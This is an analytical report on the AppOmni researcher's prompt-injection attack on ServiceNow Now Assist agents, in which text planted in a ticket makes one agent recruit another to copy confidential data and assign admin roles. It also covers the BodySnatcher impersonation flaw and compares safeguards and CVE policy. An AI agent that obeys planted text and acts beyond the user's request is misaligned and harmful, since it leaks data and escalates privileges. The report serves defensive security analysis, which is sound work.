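Costello reports that prompt injection protection was on throughout his tests, but he doesn't say which mode he used. The July 2025 edition of ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* describes a filter that logs attacks by default, with blocking as an option. Snyder's FAQ and a guide that Anthony JC posted on ServiceNow's community site in June 2025 give the same default. If Costello kept the default, Guardian could have detected and logged the planted text but still let the agents copy the ticket.

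AppOmni lists among its key takeaways that the attack works "even with protection features enabled". This is true, but the published test can't establish that the filter failed to recognise the attack, as readers might infer. Guardian's log from the test session would help, but AppOmni doesn't mention one. An entry for the planted ticket would mean that detection worked and the mode was the problem, while a missing entry would suggest that Guardian didn't detect the text.

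Log mode can preserve evidence of how a theft happened. If Guardian flagged the request, an investigator could still read the planted instructions in its log, even if the record agent had erased them from the ticket.

### The default changes in 2026

ServiceNow gives the default as block and log, at medium severity, in the March 2026 edition of the same page, for the Australia release. At low severity, the filter flags the slightest hint of manipulation, at medium, clear or moderate attempts, and at high, only near-certain ones. A skill is a single generative feature, such as summarising an incident. The default excludes Platform and custom skills, which administrators must configure themselves.

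ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian*, an overview with the same date, still describes logging as the default and advises customers to review the logs before they turn on blocking. A ServiceNow copy of the configuration page for German users, also with that date, lists the old default too. Most likely ServiceNow changed the setting and updated only one of the pages. Administrators can check which mode is on in the instance itself.

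Guardian's stricter default might not cover the record agent, because Platform skills are exempt from it. ServiceNow doesn't explain whether its ready-made AI agents count as Platform skills, ordinary Now Assist skills or neither, but the record agent could plausibly fall under Platform because it works across many kinds of ticket. Administrators can reduce this doubt by choosing block mode for the whole instance, because Guardian applies the stricter of the instance's setting and the skill's own.

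### Does Guardian scan ticket text?

The attacker in Costello's test never typed anything into the chat, so Guardian could catch the planted text only by scanning what a tool retrieves from a ticket.

ServiceNow's prompt injection filter probably receives the ticket's description. The Zurich edition of ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian*, dated July 2025, says that prompt injection detection covers all generative AI applications and features, and the company's *Use AI Guardian features in AI Admin Center*, from July 2026, gives the same scope. An agent's loop puts the ticket's description into the next request to the model, so a filter that checks every request should receive it. The ServiceNow employee MdKamranA, in *ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian*, writes that the filter analyses "all incoming payloads". Anthony JC specifically mentions instructions hidden in task notes and user comments,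 though that is a community member's description, not the company's.

There are also reasons to doubt that Guardian would have stopped the attack. ServiceNow's *Enable Now Assist Guardian for AI agents* (June 2026) is mainly about offensive messages that people send. In its example, Guardian finds harmful content at the first step of a workflow and ends the run, whereas an agent reads a planted ticket partway through. MdKamranA describes an exclusion list, which lets each Now Assist service leave out context that Guardian doesn't need to evaluate. The list is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but a customer would need to know whether it includes ticket descriptions.

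Other vendors are more explicit. The data company Snowflake states in *Cortex AI Guardrails* that its guardrails "scan tool outputs". Its block mode also works differently. It flags the suspicious text so that the model can ignore it.

Timing also matters. Guardian runs at the same time as the main model, according to Snyder, and ServiceNow usually describes blocking as hiding the response from the user. Hiding the response is enough for a summary, where the harm lies in what the user reads. But an agent's response may be a tool call, and hiding the final message from the administrator wouldn't undo a change to a ticket. To prevent that change, the platform would have to hold each tool call until Guardian had finished checking. The June 2026 page suggests Guardian can do something like this, since it can terminate an agent's plan. If so, block mode would have stopped Costello's attack just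 after the categorising agent read the planted ticket, provided the filter recognised the text.

### How reliable the filter is

ServiceNow acknowledges that Guardian "may not identify every prompt injection attempt". It is harder to find out how many attempts it misses. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian Model Card* currently lists two models but omits the accuracy figures that Snyder mentions.

Those two models are also newer than the filter Snyder described, which used ServiceNow's own small language model. According to MdKamranA, a fast model from the company Virtue AI now scans everything, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reviews whatever the first model flags. The second model can correct a false alarm, but it can't catch an attack the first model missed, because it receives only flagged text. Because the models have changed, Costello's result from 2025 shows little about how well today's filter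 works.

Some customers' agents may not use these models. MdKamranA says that agents running on language models hosted on Microsoft's Azure use Microsoft's filter by default, and that those running on Amazon-hosted models use Amazon's. *Configuring Now Assist Guardian*, by ServiceNow employee Sharon Barnes, gives ServiceNow's own filter as the default and doesn't mention this rule.

Even a good filter leaves some risk when an attacker can file many tickets. In the earlier illustration, each ticket worked one time in twenty, so fifty tickets gave the attacker a 92% chance of at least one success. Suppose a filter in block mode stops 90% of these tickets, each independently. Each ticket then works one time in two hundred, and the chance for fifty tickets falls to 22%. The attacker would also leave about forty-five entries in Guardian's log, which someone should notice. But real attempts aren't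 independent, because a filter that misses one wording will probably miss it again, so the true chance could be much higher or lower.

Blocking has drawbacks besides stopping some legitimate requests by mistake. Barnes warns that it can slow responses, while Snyder expects no noticeable delay. It can also confuse staff. In Snyder's example, the user sees only that there was an error summarising the incident. An administrator who gets a message like that from the planted ticket may assume the system has a temporary fault and try again.

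MdKamranA writes that future versions of the filter will check claims against the platform's records. For example, if a message says a manager has approved a $10,000 reimbursement, the filter will look for that approval. This would help against false claims of permission, but Costello's planted text made no such claim.

ServiceNow's *Configure security controls* calls Guardian "a runtime layer, not an access layer", meaning it works separately from the rules about who may do what. OpenAI recommends in its guidance on agent security for businesses that those rules stay effective even when an agent is mistaken. A customer who follows that advice has to assume that some planted text will get past Guardian.

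### Human approval

If the record agent's update tool had been in supervised mode, the platform would have paused before changing the planted ticket and waited for the administrator. This assumes that supervision was working, since one system property can override it. The tool's default mode in 2025 is unknown.

ServiceNow's page on adding tools doesn't show what an approval request looks like. Going by the company's 2026 description of the record agent, the administrator would probably see INC0000002 with a proposed new description. The administrator could notice that something was wrong because they had asked for a category, not a new description, and because the proposed text would be about somebody else's problem.

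Both clues are easy to miss. The administrator expects some change to this ticket, so a request to update it looks normal. A screen that gives only the ticket number and the words "update record" shows neither clue. If the model writes the explanation, the planted text may have influenced that too. A useful approval screen would list the field, its old contents and its new contents, all supplied by the platform itself.

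AppOmni recommends supervising all tools that perform "CRUD operations" (create, read, update and delete). Taken literally, this includes lookups. Supervising the lookup would give the administrator an earlier and clearer warning, because the record agent would ask to open INC0000001 during work on INC0000002. But agents look things up constantly, and most of these requests would be harmless.

Costello writes that supervised mode lets users review each action, "drastically reducing the risk of a successful attack", but he gives no measurement. AppOmni doesn't report testing how many people would reject the malicious update, and ServiceNow recommends the mode for sensitive actions without giving a success rate. The claim is reasonable for an attentive user but may not hold on a busy service desk.

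If a service desk handled 2,000 tickets a day, with one ten-second approval per ticket, approvals would take about five and a half hours of staff time a day. If one ticket in 100,000 were malicious, staff would see one roughly every fifty working days, after approving about 100,000 ordinary changes. By then, they would probably no longer be reading each one carefully.

Customers set the mode for each tool separately, so they can reduce the number of approval requests. A tool that can only choose a category from a fixed list could run autonomously, since a wrong category does little harm and is easy to fix. Tools that rewrite free text, send email or assign roles would wait for approval. Supervision should work best for role assignments, because a request to make an unfamiliar user an administrator is much harder to overlook than a changed paragraph.

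The person approving may also know very little about the task. According to ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action*, an automated process can start an agent, and its builder can name a "support user" to review the agent's actions. For workflows that run on a record's form, ServiceNow's *In-product experience for agentic workflows* says that only the person named in the "Supervised by" field can answer the workflow's questions. Costello's administrator could at least have compared the proposed change with their own request, but a support user who never made a request would have to work out what the agent was supposed to do.

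### Separate teams

A customer could instead assign the record agent to a different assistant, which would put it on a different team from the categorising agent. When the categorising agent could not carry out the planted instructions, the Orchestrator would search that agent's team and find no agent able to rewrite a description. The attack would then fail without anyone having to notice it.

If only one agent in a team of ten can rewrite records, moving it out of the team removes every pair in which a read-only agent could recruit it, even though that eliminates only nine of the forty-five possible pairs. AppOmni goes further and recommends that each team contain only the agents needed for one specific task.

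Even with agents separated into teams, the categorising agent could follow the planted text as far as its tools allow, for example by giving an urgent ticket the wrong category. AppOmni acknowledges this and says that separation limits the damage to the actions available within the team.

The other team is the bigger worry. If the administrator uses the second assistant to ask the record agent to tidy up INC0000002, the record agent reads the planted text itself. It already has the tools to look up one ticket and update another, so it needs no other agent's help. Separation would have stopped the attack Costello published, but it wouldn't protect a customer whose staff use the record agent directly on tickets from strangers, which is a large part of what the agent is for.

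Separating the agents also removes some of the convenience customers paid for. In the earlier example of the failing remote connection, the service desk worker would have to ask for the category in one place and the repair article in another. The customer could build a workflow that connects the agents, but planted text might then reach the record agent through the handover.

Somebody also has to keep the teams separate. A colleague who later adds the record agent to the first assistant, perhaps because staff complained about the two requests, would reopen the path and get no warning.

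### Role masking

Role masking limits an agent to those of the invoking user's roles that also appear on a list approved for that agent. In the notation of sets:

effective roles = invoking user's roles ∩ approved roles

Masking can only remove roles, so the agent doesn't get a role on the approved list unless the user has it too. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* (November 2026) presents masking as a way to reduce the "blast radius" of any "prompt-driven error or misuse", a description that fits Costello's attack well.

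Masks can apply at several levels. ServiceNow gives the order of checks as follows:

1. The platform checks the user's roles against the workflow's ACLs.
2. It applies the workflow's mask, if there is one.
3. It checks the remaining roles against the agent's ACLs.
4. It applies the agent's mask.
5. It checks what is left against the tool's ACLs, if the tool has any.
6. If the tool is a skill with its own mask, it applies that too.

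Costello's agents shared no workflow, so the first two checks wouldn't apply. ServiceNow doesn't explain what happens when one agent discovers another, but it says that an agent can inherit its identity from a "parent agent". If the categorising agent counts as the record agent's parent, the record agent would keep only the roles that both agents' masks allow. If the Orchestrator invokes the record agent directly for the user, only the record agent's own mask would apply.

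Suppose the administrator has three roles: "admin", "itil" (used by service desk workers), and a role that opens HR cases. The record agent's approved list contains only "itil", so the agent has the same access as an ordinary service desk worker, whatever else the administrator can do. The table is based on the assumptions that anyone with "itil" can read and update open incidents, and that both tickets in the test are open incidents.

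| What the planted text asks for | Role needed | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the confidential ticket | itil | Allowed | Allowed |
| Copy its text into the planted ticket | itil | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read a confidential HR case | HR role | Allowed | Blocked |
| Make the attacker an administrator | admin | Allowed | Blocked |

Masking would prevent the worst of Costello's three results but not the main one, because the "itil" role that the agent needs to do its job is also enough for the theft. To block the copying, the customer would have to remove the agent's access to one of the two tickets, for example by keeping confidential incidents behind a separate role that isn't on the list.

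The example is consistent with ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (September 2026), which gives the intersection rule as the first rule of masking. But ACLs can test things other than roles. Masking changes the agent's roles but not its identity, so the agent could presumably still read a ticket that the administrator can open only because they filed it.

Tools that run scripts are another possible gap. Chen recommends that builders use the function GlideRecordSecure in such tools "for better security". It checks ACLs when it reads or writes a record, while the ordinary version doesn't. A script tool built with the ordinary version might bypass the mask and every other limit on the user's roles.

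Approved lists can also grow, because ServiceNow ships its agents with a minimum set of roles and, since November 2026, has documented how each business unit can add its own. HR could add its role to the record agent's list without IT's administrators hearing about it, and the third row of the table would then change to "allowed" whenever the invoking user has that role.

### Why masking doesn't apply to an AI user

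ServiceNow doesn't let administrators mask the roles of an agent that runs as an AI user, under its own dedicated account. *Implement access control in AI agents* explains that the builder of a dynamic user agent can't know who will invoke it, so the builder needs a limit that works for everyone, including people with high privileges. The builder of an AI user agent chooses the account's roles and can choose fewer.

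This makes sense if builders do choose fewer roles. An AI user with only the "itil" role would give the same results as the masked agent in the table. But ServiceNow also recommends AI users for agents that need more access than the people who invoke them, and those agents have no mask to limit their access. If an AI user starts a workflow that calls a dynamic user agent, that agent's mask does apply, and it restricts the AI user's roles.

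### When masking became available

Customers didn't have role masking when Costello ran his tests. Chen says it arrived in December 2025 with Zurich Patch 4 and Yokohama Patch 11, and is a required part of setting up an agent. The earliest documentation is ServiceNow's *Role masking in Now Assist AI agents*, dated 4 November 2025, about two weeks before Costello published. If that date is right, ServiceNow must have been working on masking before his post appeared. He had already contacted the company by then, so his report may or may not have influenced that work.

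ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management* says that the ready-made IT agents come with "pre-defined roles", but it doesn't list those roles, so it is unclear how narrow they are. A customer who has to fill in a list of approved roles could still approve every role the agent might ever need.

A system property controls the whole role masking feature. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* lists the property's default value as true but its "fallback value" as false, which appears to mean that masking is off if the property is missing from an instance. ServiceNow tells administrators to make sure the property exists. It also warns that a mask can block access an agent legitimately needs, which is the main drawback of using one.

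A related change would not have stopped the attack. New instances of the Australia release will not run an agent unless somebody has created a rule about who may invoke it, but the administrator in Costello's attack was allowed to use both agents.

### Monitoring as a supplement

Monitoring can limit the damage from an attack that gets past the other safeguards. AppOmni recommends watching the agents' conversations with each other as well as their actions, and sells AgentGuard for this purpose. ServiceNow's own tools cover some of this monitoring. According to its Zurich release notes, administrators can review what agents have done on an activity page, and since Patch 4 they can receive email alerts about unexpected agent behaviour. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian analytics* describes a dashboard that shows what the filter has caught.

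ServiceNow's alerts and kill switch seem better suited to failures that generate a lot of activity than to Costello's attack. Customers set the thresholds for the alerts, and one extra lookup and one extra update may not cross any of them. The kill switch disables an agent when something triggers it repeatedly on the same record, but the planted ticket only has to work once.

A useful alert for this attack would fire when an agent accesses a ticket the user never mentioned. Legitimate work would also trigger it, such as linking an incident to an earlier one with the same cause, so someone would have to review each alert.

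An administrator who gets a prompt alert can remove a wrongly assigned role, perhaps before anyone uses it. If they are quick, they can also restore the planted ticket's description before the attacker reads it, but they can't recall an email that has already been sent. According to Snyder, Guardian's monitoring mode works from a log that the platform keeps for 30 days, which limits how far back an administrator can look.

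### Comparing the safeguards

Putting the agents in separate teams would have been the most dependable protection against the attack as Costello published it, because it doesn't rely on a filter recognising the text or a person noticing the change. It works much better with a supervised update tool, which covers cases where staff use the record agent directly. Customers could have set up both in 2025. Role masking is also worth adding because of the admin role, as is Guardian in block mode because it catches some attacks, but neither would justify letting the record agent change tickets without approval.

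| Safeguard | When it acts | Would it have stopped the copying? | What remains possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, log mode | After an agent reads the planted ticket | No | The whole attack, with a log entry if Guardian recognises the text | Somebody has to read the logs |
| Guardian, block mode | After an agent reads the planted ticket | Only if it scans ticket text, recognises the attack and holds the tool call | Any attack it misses | Blocked legitimate requests, possible delays |
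| Supervised update tool | Before the record agent changes the planted ticket | Yes, if the administrator notices and rejects the change | Changes that people approve without reading | Staff time and attention |
| Record agent on a separate team | When the categorising agent looks for help | Yes | Misuse of each team's own tools, including the record agent's when staff use it directly | Requests that need both agents fail or take two steps |
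| Role masking, "itil" only | When the record agent uses a tool | No, if support staff can read and update both tickets | Anything an ordinary support worker could do | Blocked legitimate access, lists to maintain |

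## Whether an unsafe default should be handled as a vulnerability

Customers can separate their agents or supervise their tools only if they know they need to. They learn about most security flaws through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue. Each entry names the affected product and versions, usually with a severity score, so a security team can check whether it runs the affected software and install the vendor's fix. ServiceNow instead treated agent discovery as a configuration issue, so each customer had to hear about the risk from AppOmni, the press or ServiceNow's updated help text, and then work out which settings to change.

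In the same autumn, ServiceNow gave a CVE to another of Costello's findings, which involved the same record agent.

### BodySnatcher

The other finding was the impersonation flaw, CVE-2025-12420, which AppOmni calls BodySnatcher. Outside chat programs reach Virtual Agent through connectors called providers. ServiceNow had shipped the providers for AI agents with the same fixed password on every customer's instance. An outsider with that password could pose as any user whose email address they knew, because the provider didn't ask for a second proof of identity.

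An internal conversation topic made this much worse because it could run any active agent the impersonated user had permission to invoke, even one that nobody had added to an assistant. Costello posed as an administrator and had the record agent create a new account with the admin role.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it a week later and emailed customers the same day. On 12 January, it published the flaw's entry in the CVE Program's catalogue, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The next day the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026), encouraged administrators to apply the updates, although most customers on ServiceNow's cloud had nothing left to do by then.

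According to AppOmni, ServiceNow replaced the shared password and removed the record agent from customers' instances. ServiceNow's CVE entry mentions a security update but not the agent. The company's documentation from August 2026 still describes an agent with the same name, so ServiceNow may have brought back a revised version.

The removal may also have broken Costello's discovery attack before the public knew about it. AppOmni describes the removal as part of ServiceNow's "immediate response", which would put it about three weeks before the discovery post of 19 November. That post describes the record agent as ready-made and doesn't mention its removal. Customers who had copied the agent, or built a similar one, would still have been exposed.

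BodySnatcher also provides evidence about the default mode of the record agent's tools. During the demonstration, the agent stopped twice to ask for confirmation because its tool for creating records was in supervised mode. Costello designed the demonstration to work on any customer's instance, so ServiceNow presumably shipped the tool that way. AppOmni doesn't say so, but the update tool probably shipped in supervised mode too, in which case someone must have switched it to autonomous mode before the discovery test.

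Supervision didn't stop BodySnatcher, because the attacker was posing as the administrator and could approve each step.

In BodySnatcher, the record agent wrote to the tables for users and role assignments, although Costello's discovery post says it could work with tables in the task family. So it may also have been the agent that assigned the admin role in his discovery tests.

One reason for ServiceNow to treat the two findings differently is that BodySnatcher needed no account and no action by an employee. Another is that nobody had a legitimate use for a password that every customer shared, so ServiceNow could replace it without removing a feature. ServiceNow can't justify the difference by calling one finding a flaw in code and the other a matter of settings, because a shared password and a missing identity check are also settings, and AppOmni says customers could have required multi-factor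 authentication for the providers.

### The CVE rules on insecure defaults

The CVE Program authorises many vendors, including ServiceNow, to assign identifiers for their own products, so ServiceNow had the first say on whether agent discovery should get one. ServiceNow also assigned the identifier for BodySnatcher.

When Costello published his discovery findings, the rules in force were the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025). They recommend treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not changes to the defaults that are well documented and made by an authorised user. They don't explain what makes a default insecure.

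The current edition of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) is more specific. It took effect on 25 August, so it can't show whether ServiceNow decided correctly in 2025, but it would presumably apply to a new request. The table applies the edition's tests to agent discovery.

| Test in the 2026 rules | How it applies to agent discovery |
|---|---|
| Defaults with surprising or poorly documented security effects should count as vulnerabilities | Fits well. Administrators who put two agents on one assistant also created a team, and some setup instructions didn't mention this |
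| Defaults that allow direct exploitation should count | Fits only if the record agent's update tool came in autonomous mode, which now looks unlikely |
| Consistently well-documented and widely known defaults may be excluded | Hard for ServiceNow to rely on, since AppOmni reports that most administrators don't know about the components behind discovery |
| Well-documented changes to the defaults by an authorised user should not count | Fits an administrator who switched the update tool to autonomous mode |
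| Getting past an imperfect detection filter should not count | Rules out a CVE based only on Guardian's failure to stop the planted text |

ServiceNow's best argument is that an attacker could gain nothing from its defaults until a customer made a tool autonomous. The CVE Program advises against calling something a vulnerability if it has no security impact, and AppOmni reports an impact only with autonomous tools. But an administrator who allowed automatic updates was trusting the staff who could request them, and had no obvious reason to think that the author of a ticket could direct the same tool through another agent.

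The case for a CVE seems slightly stronger. The CVE Program tells vendors to lean towards assigning an identifier when they can't reach a clear decision. It also recommends one for any vulnerability that requires people other than the vendor to act or assess their risk, and here customers had to do all the work. But these are recommendations, so ServiceNow could decline without breaking a mandatory rule.

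The CVE program forbids vendors to base the decision to assign an identifier solely on whether a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. That rule was contentious. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* describes a debate in which many people felt strongly that misconfigured cloud services shouldn't get identifiers, even when the vendor's own default is known to be insecure.

One practical objection to issuing a CVE is that the entry lists products and versions, while a Now Assist customer's exposure depended on settings. Security software that checks only version numbers would have produced the same alert for a customer with supervised tools as for one whose agents could rewrite tickets freely. The entry could have described the risky combination of settings, but someone would still have had to check each instance by hand.

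The 2026 rules also give vendors an awkward incentive to document risky defaults rather than change them. If a vendor documents a risky default well enough, and the default becomes widely known, the vendor may decide that it isn't a vulnerability. ServiceNow's updated help text wouldn't clearly meet that standard, because the public documentation still lacks a plain warning.

No CVE for agent discovery appears to exist. AppOmni's post on discovery doesn't mention one or say whether Costello asked for one. Radical Notion's *ServiceNow Now Assist AI Agents Vulnerabilities* lists only one CVE for the product, with the same severity score as BodySnatcher. Techzine describes three critical ServiceNow flaws from August 2026, but they let attackers inject code or database commands and are unrelated to agent discovery.

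Someone could still request a CVE identifier. Under the 2026 rules, if a finding is public and the vendor refuses to assign one or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. The Root could decide that one does, even though ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended.

### How Google and Amazon responded

Google dealt with a similar problem by removing some of the automation that caused it. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a Pillar Security report, examines the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, which developers use to build agents. One agent there sorted code changes that anyone could propose, and another acted only on comments from trusted contributors. The sorting agent posted its comments through a trusted account, so planted text could make it write the comment that started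 the other agent.

In this case, a less privileged agent did trigger a more privileged one. Some press coverage wrongly said this had happened at ServiceNow. Lisichkin tested the attack in a copy of Google's setup. With the second agent's credential, an attacker could edit other people's comments and make a malicious code change look as if a reviewer had approved it. Lisichkin soon found a similar weakness in a newer pair of agents in the same repository, one of which had access to credentials for Google's cloud.

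Google accepted the two reports in early June 2026. It paid no reward for the first because a person would still have had to merge the malicious code, but it tightened the repository's security. By 2 July it had removed the newer agents' workflows, and on 21 July it confirmed that it had fixed the problem. Google judged the second finding less serious than it looked because changes in the repository had to pass another internal review before reaching Google's own code.

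Lisichkin doesn't mention a CVE, and one would have added little. The weakness was in the automation Google used to run its repository, so Google could fix it without any action from the kit's users. Google's response is still relevant to ServiceNow because Google disputed how serious the findings were and removed the cause anyway. Its choice was easier, though, because only the repository's maintainers lost the automation, whereas ServiceNow would be changing a feature that its customers pay for.

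Amazon's response was closer to ServiceNow's. In April 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*. The paper describes tests of cooperating agents on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. The tests used a sample application about household energy, in which one agent coordinated three specialists.

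The researchers attacked it through its chatbot, as an ordinary user could. They got agents to describe their instructions and tools, and got one to file a fraudulent refund ticket. These attacks were simpler than Costello's in that the attacker spoke to the agents directly and didn't have to wait for someone else to open a ticket.

Bedrock's protections were off during the tests. Amazon suggested turning on its guardrail against prompt attacks, and Unit 42 confirmed that this stopped every attack it had demonstrated. Unit 42 reported no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Bedrock customers were still responsible for using the guardrail, but they had outside evidence that it stopped these attacks. ServiceNow's customers had no comparable evidence for Guardian's block mode.

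Another Amazon case is an even closer parallel. Unit 42 found that default roles in AgentCore, a Bedrock service for running agents, gave each agent far too much access, so an attacker who took over one could read other agents' memories. Amazon responded by adding a warning to its documentation that the default roles were "designed for development and testing purposes" and not recommended for production.

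Like ServiceNow, Amazon responded to a finding about defaults by changing its documentation. But Amazon's warning is public and advises customers not to use the default for real work, while ServiceNow's clarification seems to be visible only to customers.

### ServiceNow's access defaults since September 2025

The defaults ServiceNow has tightened govern who may use an agent and with which roles. The company doesn't appear to have announced any change to the automatic teams or to an agent's discoverable status.

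| Date | Release | Change | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Zurich Patch 1, Yokohama Patch 6 | Builders must choose who can discover and use an agent, and which identity it runs under | Agents that builders set up or edit in the updated studio |
| December 2025 | Zurich Patch 4, Yokohama Patch 11 | Builders must also configure role masking | Agents that builders set up or edit in the updated studio |
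| Probably mid-2026 | Zurich Patch 10, Australia Patch 3 | The platform denies access to agents, workflows and skills unless a rule allows it | Newly activated instances only |

Some of these dates are inferred. Chen describes the September settings in an undated guide, but one screenshot is timestamped 9 September 2025, ten weeks before Costello published. ServiceNow lists the later patches on a page dated July 2025, so its release notes don't show when they came out. Chen places Patch 4 in December, and Techzine's report on the August 2026 flaws mentions Zurich Patch 12. That is roughly one patch a month, which suggests that Patch 10 came out around June 2026.

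ServiceNow doesn't link any of these changes to AppOmni. The September settings can't have been a reaction to the published post, and no source connects them with Costello's private contact with the company.

ServiceNow states that the deny-by-default rule covers newly activated instances and that earlier releases allowed access by default. Existing customers therefore have to find any agents without an access rule and write one for each. Chen recommends that customers review the access controls on their existing agents. Such a review wouldn't have stopped Costello's attack, but it is worth doing because an agent with no rule may be open to people who shouldn't have access to it.

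Protecting only new instances is also slow. If the number of ServiceNow instances grew by a hypothetical 15% a year and none closed, about a third of instances would have started with the safer default after three years. The other two-thirds would still depend on somebody doing the review.

### Changing discovery for existing customers

ServiceNow could go further and change how discovery works on the instances it hosts. The BodySnatcher fix shows that the company can quickly reach most customers this way, including those who never read security news.

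The main argument against a sudden change is that it would break requests that work today. If a service desk handled 2,000 requests a day and 3% of them needed an agent found through discovery, 60 would fail on the first day. Many affected customers may already supervise their tools, and those customers would lose a useful feature for little extra safety.

ServiceNow also can't simply make every agent undiscoverable, because staff would apparently lose access to those agents in chat. It would first have to create a separate setting for requests from other agents.

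ServiceNow could avoid most of the disruption with a separate setting for recruitment between agents. New instances could start with recruitment off, much as they now start with access denied. ServiceNow could probably use its records of tool executions to identify existing customers whose agents haven't recently recruited one another. Those customers would be unlikely to notice if it turned recruitment off for them too.

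Customers who use discovery could keep it, but the platform would require the user's approval before a recruited agent changed a record, assigned a role or sent an email, whatever mode the tool was in. Recruited agents could still look things up without approval.

This would still slow down some legitimate work, and busy staff might approve requests without reading them. But closing a path that most customers never deliberately opened is worth these modest drawbacks. ServiceNow should give administrators notice and a way to opt out, so that a service desk with good reasons to rely on automatic updates has time to test the change or can keep its current setup.
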